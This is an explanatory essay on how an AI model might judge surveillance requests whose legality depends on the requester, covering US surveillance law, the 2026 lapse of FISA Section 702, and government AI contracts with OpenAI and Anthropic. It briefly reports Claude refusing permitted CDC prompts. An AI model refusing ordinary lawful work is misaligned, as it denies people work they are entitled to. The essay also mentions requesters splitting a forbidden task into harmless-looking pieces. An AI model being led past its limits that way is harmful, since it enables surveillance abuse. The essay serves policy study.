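# How an AI model could judge requests whose legality depends on who is asking

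## Why the same task can be lawful for one requester and unlawful for another

Police officers, intelligence analysts, companies and private people ask AI models to do similar tasks, such as reading files, finding a name or putting events in order. Who asks usually makes no legal difference, but some tasks are lawful only for certain people acting for certain purposes. Surveillance is the main example. In the United States, the strictest rules protect "US persons", the term in intelligence law for citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain American associations and companies. Whether someone may search a US person's messages can depend on who employs the searcher, why they are searching, what paperwork they have and where the data came from. An AI model that runs the search has little of this information.

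A model acts on the instructions of its principals: the developer that trained it, the organisation that deploys it (such as a software firm or a government agency) and the user who types the request. Any of them can be wrong or lying when they tell the model that a search is lawful. Four approaches have supporters. The model can defer to the government's view of the law, it can refuse certain tasks whoever asks, a system outside the model can check the requester's authority, or the model can judge legality itself. How well any of these could work depends on what makes a request lawful or unlawful.

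### One request, six requesters

Someone might ask an AI model to "search this email archive and report whom this person met and when". This is a small job for a current model, and the work is the same whoever asks. The model would pull out the calendar invitations, restaurant bookings and "running ten minutes late" messages and arrange them by date.

The federal Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to get into other people's stored messages without authorisation, but it exempts users dealing with their own mail. Legality therefore depends on whose account it is, and a requester who owns the account raises almost no legal question. Work accounts are a little less clear, because the employer that runs the mail system has rights of its own.

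An estranged spouse who has guessed the password may want the same list for a divorce case. Marriage gives no general right to read a partner's mail. Under the Stored Communications Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, legality depends on whether the account holder permitted the access and whether that permission still stood. A claim can fail even when permission was clearly absent. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a wife's daughter-in-law guessed the answers to the husband's security questions and read his Yahoo mail for evidence of an affair. The South Carolina Supreme Court held that the messages, which he had already opened and left on the server, were not in "electronic storage" under the Stored Communications Act, so his claim under that statute failed. Other courts read the phrase more broadly, and state privacy and computer-crime laws may also apply.

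A detective with a warrant may run the search even if the owner objects. A warrant is a judge's permission for a particular search. The judge gives it only on probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a search without a warrant is ordinarily unreasonable, with some exceptions. The Stored Communications Act lets the government compel an email provider to hand over messages and records if it has the right legal process, which ranges from a subpoena to a warrant depending on the data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office. The legality of this detective's search depends on the warrant existing and on what it covers. For example, a warrant for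 one month of messages about a burglary does not cover ten years of unrelated messages.

Without a warrant, the same detective working the same case normally cannot lawfully search the contents of the messages in the same archive. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored by their provider. Consent can make the search lawful. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police said the suspect gave them a passcode and permission to search a phone. They found on it a conversation with ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

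The detective could also put the question to other data. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in 1976, people have no constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to stretch the doctrine over 127 days of phone-location records, partly because a phone logs its position without its owner doing anything. Yet federal courts have so far generally let police consult databases of licence-plate sightings without a warrant. So a detective who wants to know whom somebody met, and when, might need a warrant for the email and for the phone's movements, and none to look up where the person's car was. (Agencies can also buy location records from brokers, which raises a separate argument.)

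The fifth requester is an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The analyst's archive comes from foreign intelligence collection, most of which happens under two legal authorities. One of them, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct American communications companies to help. The court does not rule on individual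 targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025.

The other authority is Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence collection outside the statutes, much of it overseas. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the order allows agencies to collect intelligence in bulk, with no particular target, and that no court supervises the collection. In one programme, codenamed SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

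Suppose the NSA collected the archive lawfully and the person of interest is a foreign arms dealer living abroad. The analyst needs no warrant, but this depends on the dealer's nationality and location, and on whether the search has a foreign-intelligence purpose. If the dealer turns out to hold a green card, the dealer counts as a US person, and Section 702 forbids agencies to target US persons intentionally, even abroad. The analyst's search also becomes a US-person query, which is a search of already collected data with a term meant to find information about a US person. Such queries must follow court-approved rules, and minimization procedures limit what agencies may keep and share about US persons.

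The last requester is an FBI agent who searches the same data for an American's messages. The data includes such messages when an American wrote to a target or a target wrote to them, which the agencies call incidental collection. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the agent's position with an imaginary suspect, Bob Smith. The investigator needs a warrant to make Bob's email provider hand over his messages, but can search the Section 702 database for Bob's identifiers without one and read whatever messages of his the programme has collected.

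Courts disagree about when the government may lawfully search messages it has collected under Section 702. In the leading case, a permanent resident named Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in 2019 that the government had collected his messages lawfully, but that searching them afterwards was a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. The court thought it mattered "who is querying what database". It reasoned that an FBI agent who searches the FBI's own files is doing something close to ordinary police work, while an agent who searches another agency's vast store of foreign intelligence may not be.

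The trial court then held, in a ruling that became public in early 2025, that such a search presumptively needs a warrant. The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, but the judge answered that the searches had stretched over many months and that the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, however, had held in 2024 that US-person queries under approved procedures need no warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the case was back before the Second Circuit in March 2026. If the ruling survives, a trial court in New York could exclude the results of a search that the surveillance court permits.

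Defenders of the practice say the agent is only reading what the government already has. CSIS's *Section 702*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, compares it to a tax-fraud inquiry, in which the FBI needs no warrant to get a suspect's returns from the tax service. That comparison only partly supports their case, because for most non-tax crimes federal law requires investigators to get a judge's order first, even though the government already holds the returns. The Second Circuit instead compared the practice to searching a phone that police lawfully seize in an arrest, which still requires a warrant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence offers a more practical defence, that agencies often run these queries as a first step, before they have probable cause for anything. Hindering such queries is a real drawback of a warrant rule, but searches without probable cause are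 also what worries the rule's supporters.

### Why identity settles so little

A requester's job alone doesn't settle whether a request is lawful. Two of the six requesters are the same detective, and an FBI agent can also follow or break the rules while in the same job. Just Security reports that the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations in the Bureau's searches, including searches for people whom police had arrested at protests and checks on political donors. Those agents worked for the right agency and had access to the database, but they had no permitted reason to search. The rules also vary by database. The FBI has specific rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans, but for data collected under Executive Order 12333 it has only a general instruction to have a valid purpose and obey the law.

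At least seven things can therefore change whether a task is lawful, and a model has more information about some than others. It normally receives a system prompt (text the deploying organisation places before the conversation), the conversation, and any files or tools that come with it.

| Variable | Where it changes the answer | What a model normally has |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Account owner or spouse | A claim in the system prompt or the conversation |
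| Legal authority | Detective with or without a warrant | Nothing, or a copy of a document it cannot authenticate |
| Purpose | FBI search for a foreign plot or for political donors | The stated purpose, if the user gives one |
| Target's status and location | Foreigner abroad or green-card holder | Hints in the files, such as addresses and languages |
| Source of the data | Email provider, Section 702, Executive Order 12333, plate readers | The data, often without a record of how anyone obtained it |
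| Approvals | FBI search with or without the required sign-off | Usually nothing |
| Date | The day before or after a judge signs | Often today's date, with knowledge of the law that stops at training |

The system prompt is the best of these sources, since it comes from an organisation that has a contract with the developer and something to lose. If an agency writes there that all users are trained analysts, that is decent evidence about who they are, but it doesn't establish whether the person in the archive being searched is American, where the archive came from, or whether a supervisor approved the search. The agency could give the model more evidence by adding detail to the prompt or connecting the model to its case records. But a stalker could also write a system prompt, and a forged warrant looks much like a real one when both are only text in a conversation.

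The files can also be misleading. Hasbajrami's case depended on his being a US person, but a lawful permanent resident's inbox may contain no trace of that status. A model that judged by language, surname or the location of the correspondents could easily put such a person in the wrong category and so apply the wrong rules. It could just as easily mistake a foreigner who writes in English from an American email address for a US person.

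Communications companies face a version of this problem too, but they are in a much better position than the model in the example, which gets only one sentence and an archive. A company that must help with Section 702 collection receives a formal directive. It can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, and the law shields it from liability for complying.

### Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and collection continued

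Whether a search is lawful can also depend on the date, which is perhaps the easiest variable to overlook because a search that was lawful last month usually still is. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and last renewed it in 2024, for two years. In that renewal, Congress also wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into the statute. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

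Section 702's renewal was due to run out on 20 April 2026, and Congress first extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three more years. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), the House bill would have raised the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write a statement for searches concerning Americans. The Senate declined to take up the bill, and the next day both chambers passed a second short extension, according to The Washington Times (2026). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Sledge (2026) recounts in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Section 702 expired on 12 June, along with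 the rest of its title of FISA.

Collection continued under transition rules that Congress passed when it created Section 702. Under those rules, any existing order or directive "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group, calculates that this lets collection run until 17 March 2027. Some commentators wondered whether companies might now refuse to cooperate because the law behind their orders had expired. The Congressional Research Service points to a precedent from 2008. After a predecessor statute expired, the government asked the surveillance court to make a company obey an earlier directive. The court held that the directive was still in effect and that the court still had the power to enforce it.

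On 11 June the NSA analyst in the example relied on a statute in force, and on 13 June on a court approval that was still in effect after the statute had lapsed. The practical answer was the same on both days, but a model could still get the law wrong. A model whose training data ended in the spring would describe Section 702 as current law, while one that had seen only the June headlines might tell the analyst that the authority had ended.

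A model also cannot look up the approval, and neither can anyone else without clearance, because the surveillance court's orders are classified when issued. In April two senior senators asked the government to publish the March order within 15 days. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in September the administration missed a statutory deadline for declassifying one of the court's opinions. The March order was still unpublished at the start of December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the volunteer-run site anoni.net.

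That summary, dated 4 December, still treated the restoration of Section 702 as an open question, and there is no sign that Congress had acted by then. In November, the Attorney General and the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence sent Congress a joint letter asking it to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Democrats won both chambers of that Congress in the midterm elections. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, wants renewal before the handover and expects "a very different 702" if it waits. Twenty-seven advocacy groups have asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, in a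 letter announced in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had not settled the matter.

The bills before Congress differ on whether the FBI agent would need a warrant to search for an American. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, so the agent could still search without one, subject to the FBI's approval rules and to how the courts interpret *Hasbajrami*. Several others, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies.

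If Congress does nothing, what is lawful will change again when the March 2026 approval runs out. For surveillance that Section 702 used to cover, the government would generally have to show the surveillance court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Congressional Research Service thinks a government agent searching for an American in data already collected would probably need an individual court order too.

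A presidential order is another possibility. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies find other ways to collect intelligence on the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

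## The view that the government decides which uses are lawful

When legality depends on facts a model cannot see and on laws that can expire overnight, one answer is to let the government decide which uses are lawful, since it knows the facts and makes the laws. A developer sells a model to an agency, the agency's lawyers and supervisors decide what they may lawfully do with it, and neither the developer nor the model adds conditions. Contracts express this as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted this standard as policy, and the White House applied much of the same reasoning to the intelligence agencies.

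### The case for deference

Surveillance trades some people's privacy for other people's safety. Supporters of deference think that voters should be able to remove whoever makes that trade, and voters cannot remove an AI company's policy team. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive that President Trump signed on 5 June, attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with elections and ends with the people who carry out a mission. A company that can veto a lawful operation is outside that chain, and so is a model, which a committee cannot question under oath.

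Supporters also point to existing oversight. Agency lawyers review programmes before they start, and inspectors general investigate them afterwards. The surveillance court approves the procedures for Section 702, and the intelligence committees in Congress see classified details that the public does not. They argue that a model that refuses a search after all these reviews overrules the people whose job is to judge whether it is lawful.

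Those people also know more. An agency normally has records of how it obtained an archive, what it knows about a target's nationality and whether a supervisor signed off. Much of this is classified, so the developer's staff could not check it even if the model flagged the request to them. A model that sees only a one-sentence request and a set of messages will sometimes refuse a lawful search, perhaps while an analyst is trying to find a hostage. It may also accept a request one day and refuse a slightly reworded version the next, so an agency can't plan an operation around it.

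Wiretap orders are a precedent for this view. A phone company that receives one checks that it is valid, then complies without reinvestigating the suspect. But an "any lawful use" contract gives the developer no order to check or contest for any particular search.

The argument from knowledge is probably the strongest, but it mainly supports deferring to an agency about facts, such as whether the arms dealer holds a green card. It gives much less reason to trust the agency's reading of a disputed law. In *Hasbajrami*, the government and a federal judge had the same facts but disagreed about whether the searches needed a warrant.

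It also matters who counts as "the government". In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Grassley about twelve cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's intelligence collection, several of them to look up partners or love interests. They worked for the government but were breaking its rules. A model that deferred to the NSA itself would have refused them, if it could have told them apart from their colleagues. An "any lawful use" term settles what the agency may do with a model, but not how the model should treat a particular user.

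### How deference became policy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) also requires models free of "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are the rules developers set for what customers may do with their models. Defense One (2026) interprets the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

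Anthropic refused such terms, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that a court blocked the Pentagon's punitive response in March. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and includes no contract terms. According to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use". A Reuters story on Hiru News relays a report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". The announcement doesn't show whether any of the other seven companies negotiated exceptions like OpenAI's.

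NSPM-11 then set policy for the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the intelligence agencies and the FBI. It does not use the phrase "any lawful use", but two of its provisions also weaken companies' ability to restrict government use. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also, as far as the law permits, order the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year.

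The Council on Foreign Relations reads the termination rule as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. That is the natural reading given the timing, but the rule's wording is broader. The policies in question include a ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so in principle an agency could also drop a company for helping with illegal spying.

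The privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The ban on unlawful surveillance does add little, because such surveillance was already unlawful. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance, which has some value, but under its last section it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

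The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the government's budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a more detailed policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the rules that define acceptable use will be secret.

### What OpenAI's contract rules out

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses of the deal that show in detail how a lawful-use term works. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". For intelligence activities, its handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes (one of them FISA), Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own directives. The original text also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Critics noticed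 the word "unconstrained", which would seem to allow monitoring under almost any constraint. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argued that the agreement permitted domestic surveillance, according to Fortune (2026).

Within days the two sides agreed on an amendment, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed it. Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with data it buys. According to TechRadar, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable surveillance within the law.

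Section 702 bans intentionally targeting US persons but still allows incidental collection of their messages. If "intentionally" means the same thing in the contract, the Pentagon could run the model over a store of foreign intercepts full of Americans' messages, as long as the Americans were not the target. A US-person query is harder to defend this way, because typing in an American's name is plainly deliberate. But the government has argued in court that searching data it already holds is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, and a lawyer who accepts that could add that a query is not "surveillance" either. The contract amendment also does not cover most foreigners living in the United States, such as a student on a visa, because they are not US persons.

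OpenAI says that later changes in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". For weapons, the published text supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, and the date already matters because NSPM-11 ordered an update of that directive. The surveillance clauses don't specify versions by date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times (to add Section 702, for example). The references to Executive Order 12333 and to "applicable" directives have no date, and a lawyer would ordinarily take "applicable" to mean whatever applies at the time. One critic told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing. An unpublished clause may fix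 the date, but the published text better supports the Pentagon's position.

The published clauses also do not specify who decides a disagreement. OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Under an ordinary federal procurement contract, the government's own contracting officer makes the first decision on a dispute. The company can appeal to a board or a court but usually has to keep working in the meantime. The military also uses more flexible agreements that need not follow those rules, and OpenAI has not said which kind this is. OpenAI would have to find out about a search of doubtful legality before it could respond, and ending the contract over one such search would be drastic.

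OpenAI might find out, because it has kept some technical control. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own "safety stack" of filters and classifiers, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the government's. So OpenAI formally accepts the lawful-use term but can still block a request. This may conflict with NSPM-11, under which no company should be able to prevent the use of a system that a mission depends on. The two are compatible if the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" qualifies the whole list of forbidden acts and the government has approved the filters. If the phrase qualifies only "materially modify", a classifier that blocks an analyst's search seems to be what the White House wants to eliminate.

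The NSA analyst from the earlier example should not be using this system anyway. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and serving them would require a new agreement. In a post that Townhall quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the requirement as a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange than a new agreement. Neither version of the requirement appears in the contract language that OpenAI published. The exclusion also doesn't clearly cover intelligence staff in the Army or in a regional command, because they do not work for an intelligence agency. The contract has a clause on "intelligence activities", which would have little purpose if nobody carried any out. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting explanations that week raised more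 questions than they answered.

### Civilian agencies stepped back from a ban on refusals

An FBI agent or an immigration officer may get an AI model under different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, and in March 2026 it drafted a clause that went further than the Pentagon's. GSA's proposed *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and added that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies.

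The same draft stated that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. But many refusals come from training, not from a filter or written instruction that the vendor can switch off. A vendor could therefore have removed its filters and still delivered a model that declined some requests, and the two sides could then have argued about whether those refusals reflected a "discretionary policy". A refusal on the ground that a search was illegal might not have counted as discretionary.

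GSA dropped both provisions in June after industry criticism, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revised licence covered only the work defined in each contract and the product's commercially available features. The paper, written by lawyers for contractors, advised clients to keep a record of government-related queries that models declined, in case questions about compliance came up later.

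The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes its main terms and mentions no revived ban on refusals. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government may suspend use of a model at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. This limits the override's effect on refusals, since it applies only when a refusal conflicts with something in the clause.

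Officials may still pressure a vendor informally. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, interviewed in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), thinks the clause's vague language on objectivity leaves "a little bit of room" for an agency to try to coerce a vendor, though much less than earlier drafts did.

### The executive writes many of the rules

The main objection to deference is that "lawful" restrains the executive less than it restrains anyone else, because the executive writes some of the rules it must follow. A president can change Executive Order 12333 with a signature, the Attorney General can rewrite the FBI's guidelines for investigations, and the Pentagon issues its own directives. Other limits are outside the executive's control, since only Congress can amend FISA and judges ultimately decide what the Fourth Amendment means. In 2008, for instance, Attorney General Michael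 Mukasey introduced guidelines, with no vote in Congress, that let FBI agents open "assessments" of people without specific factual grounds for suspecting them.

NSPM-11, for example, revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance under it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Doing so may well still be illegal, but agency staff can apply an explicit ban more easily than a general duty to respect the Constitution.

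A president may be able to depart from an executive order without formally amending it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the gist of a classified Justice Department opinion, which held that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. OpenAI's contract relies on Executive Order 12333, among other rules.

The worst precedent is the surveillance programme that President Bush authorised in October 2001. It allowed the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, when it suspected a link to terrorism, and to gather phone and internet records in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required a court order for much of this. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote an opinion that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches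 for national security. Officials refused to let the NSA's own inspector general read the opinion. If the NSA had been running an AI model under an "any lawful use" contract in 2002, the agency could truthfully have told the developer that the Justice Department had found the programme lawful.

Justice Department lawyers later concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for the Attorney General, who was in hospital, declined to certify it. Bush renewed the programme anyway, and changed it only after Comey, the FBI director and others prepared to resign. The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. In 2007 the administration moved the programme under the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which authorised a version of it, and gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from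 lawsuits.

A newer worry concerns the purposes for which the government may investigate. In September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum that directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate the networks behind domestic terrorism and political violence. It describes the beliefs that it says drive them, including hostility to capitalism and to Christianity and extreme views on migration, race and gender. The First Amendment protects people who hold those opinions, and the memorandum does not and could not make the opinions a crime. But the lawfulness of a search often depends on whether it has a proper purpose, such as preventing terrorism, and NSPM-7 may influence what officials accept as evidence of such a purpose. For example, an agent could ask a model to go through an activist group's posts and list the members who fit the description. A model that deferred to the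 government would accept the agent's claim that this was counterterrorism.

Defenders of NSPM-7 reasonably respond that it is aimed at violence, that investigators routinely consider ideology as a motive, and that the Biden administration's 2021 strategy on domestic terrorism singled out white supremacists and anti-government militias. The FBI's guidelines also forbid investigations whose only purpose is to monitor protected speech. This defense depends on the guidelines staying as they are and on agents following them.

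They also reply more broadly that somebody has to interpret the law first, and that an elected government overseen by courts and Congress is a better choice than a company. If Americans think the rules for buying data or searching intercepts are too loose, they can ask Congress to tighten them. A developer that imposes its own stricter rules, they argue, takes that decision away from voters, and another developer might impose worse ones. In their view, the post-2001 programme shows the system correcting itself, because government lawyers objected, the press exposed it, and Congress wrote a new law.

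All of that happened, but it took more than five years and depended on officials willing to refuse and on people who leaked classified information. The courts did less than the theory of oversight suggests. A federal judge held the programme illegal in 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out the next year because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own messages. Some of the overseers are also weaker now. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

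The case for deference is therefore strongest when someone outside the executive has approved the search, such as the judge who grants the detective a warrant. It is weaker for Section 702, where the surveillance court approves procedures but not individual targets, and weakest under Executive Order 12333, where no court is involved and the president can change the rules in secret. A developer that wanted to defer could still reduce the risk by writing its contract to specify the surveillance rules as of a fixed date, as OpenAI's contract does for weapons, and to name someone other than the Pentagon to settle disputes about what the rules mean.

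## The view that some surveillance should be refused whoever asks

A developer that doubts whether the word "lawful" will restrain the government can rule out certain tasks in advance for every customer, whatever order or legal opinion the customer produces. Anthropic, the main example, sells its Claude models to military and intelligence customers but does not allow them to use the models for mass surveillance of Americans. It also rules out weapons that kill without human involvement, which is a separate dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop both limits and punished it when it refused. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the punishment.

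### Why a developer might want a fixed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The first is that AI can combine personal data "automatically and at massive scale". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and a single record usually reveals little. Combining millions of them used to take more analysts than any agency could hire, which protected people regardless of what the law allowed.

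The second reason is that legislators and judges made the rules while that protection still existed. Amodei thinks that mass domestic surveillance, where it is legal, is legal only because the law has not caught up. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes an example from a court declaration by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. People generally have no expectation of privacy in public places, so a camera on a street corner raises few legal problems. But AI could combine millions of camera feeds into "real-time, population-scale tracking", which existing federal law does not address. Courts can adapt, as the Supreme Court did for phone-location records in *Carpenter*, but it ruled in 2018 on records from 2010 and 2011.

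The third reason is that mass screening would wrongly flag many innocent people. Suppose a model screens 200 million adults for 2,000 people planning attacks, finds all of them, and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. It would still flag about 200,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each real plotter. Most of them would never learn why an officer had questioned them, so they could not correct the error. Even Hasbajrami, a criminal defendant with a lawyer, learned about the Section 702 evidence only after his sentencing.

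In its filings, Anthropic also feared that using Claude for mass surveillance could lead to "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kaplan's declaration warned of misuse that would "seriously infringe Americans' rights", as quoted in a brief by the free-speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organisations.

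Some of these reasons could weaken over time. Better models would make fewer mistakes, and Congress could update the law, so the limit applies whoever is asking but need not be permanent. The reasons also differ in how well they justify overruling a customer. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei relied heavily on how Claude behaves in training and testing, though the court's summary of the emails gives no error rates. The Pentagon also tests models and knows its own work, so it could reasonably claim to be the better judge of whether Claude is reliable enough. The argument about democratic values doesn't depend on test results, but it is the one that leads people to object that nobody elected Anthropic.

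### A rule about the task needs no proof of identity

A fixed limit has a practical advantage for a model that cannot check who is asking. Suppose someone asks it to identify everyone at a protest from their phones and rank them by political activity. If the rule forbids that task, the model can refuse without knowing whether the requester is an FBI agent, a contractor or a stalker with a forged letterhead, or whether Section 702 has lapsed. Lying about their job would not help the requester, though they could still disguise the task, for instance by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

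Claude already has some rules that apply whoever asks. Anthropic has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Such a rule does little harm because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for that help. Surveillance is different because detectives and intelligence analysts do it lawfully every day.

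Ignoring who the customer is can cause problems, as it did in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic solved the problem by working with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, which meant treating the CDC differently from an unknown member of the public.

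Anthropic does the same for intelligence agencies. Its general usage policy prohibits most surveillance, but national security customers can use a separate version, Claude Gov, under a government addendum with fewer restrictions. As of January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei says he supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

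Identity therefore matters again. Anthropic can establish who the customer is through contracts and a separate model, but it is much harder for the model to determine whose data it is reading and why. Counterintelligence, for example, often concerns Americans, because a foreign government's spy may be a US citizen working in Virginia. Reading that person's messages might be permitted or might be an abuse, depending on the purpose, and the model's only information about the purpose comes from the analyst.

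The word "mass" helps with part of this problem. If a dataset covers every phone in Ohio, the model does not need any one owner's nationality, because most of the owners will be Americans.

On the Pentagon's systems, however, the limit does not guarantee a refusal. The district court found that it is "purely contractual" and that Anthropic can neither enforce it technically nor see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Claude's general training to respect privacy might still lead it to refuse some requests, but otherwise the limit depends on the Pentagon keeping its promise.

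### What counts as "mass domestic surveillance"

In *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, Wittes (2026) backs Anthropic's lawsuit and calls the company's position on mass surveillance "righteous" but not particularly clear. "Mass surveillance" is not a term of American surveillance law, and it covers both legal and illegal activities. For example, the Pentagon may film everyone who approaches its doors and match their faces against images of known terrorists, but it may not target Americans' communications in bulk without warrants. If Anthropic meant to forbid only illegal surveillance, its limit would add nothing to the Pentagon's own "all lawful uses" standard. The limit must therefore forbid some legal surveillance, but Wittes cannot tell from Anthropic's public statements which kinds.

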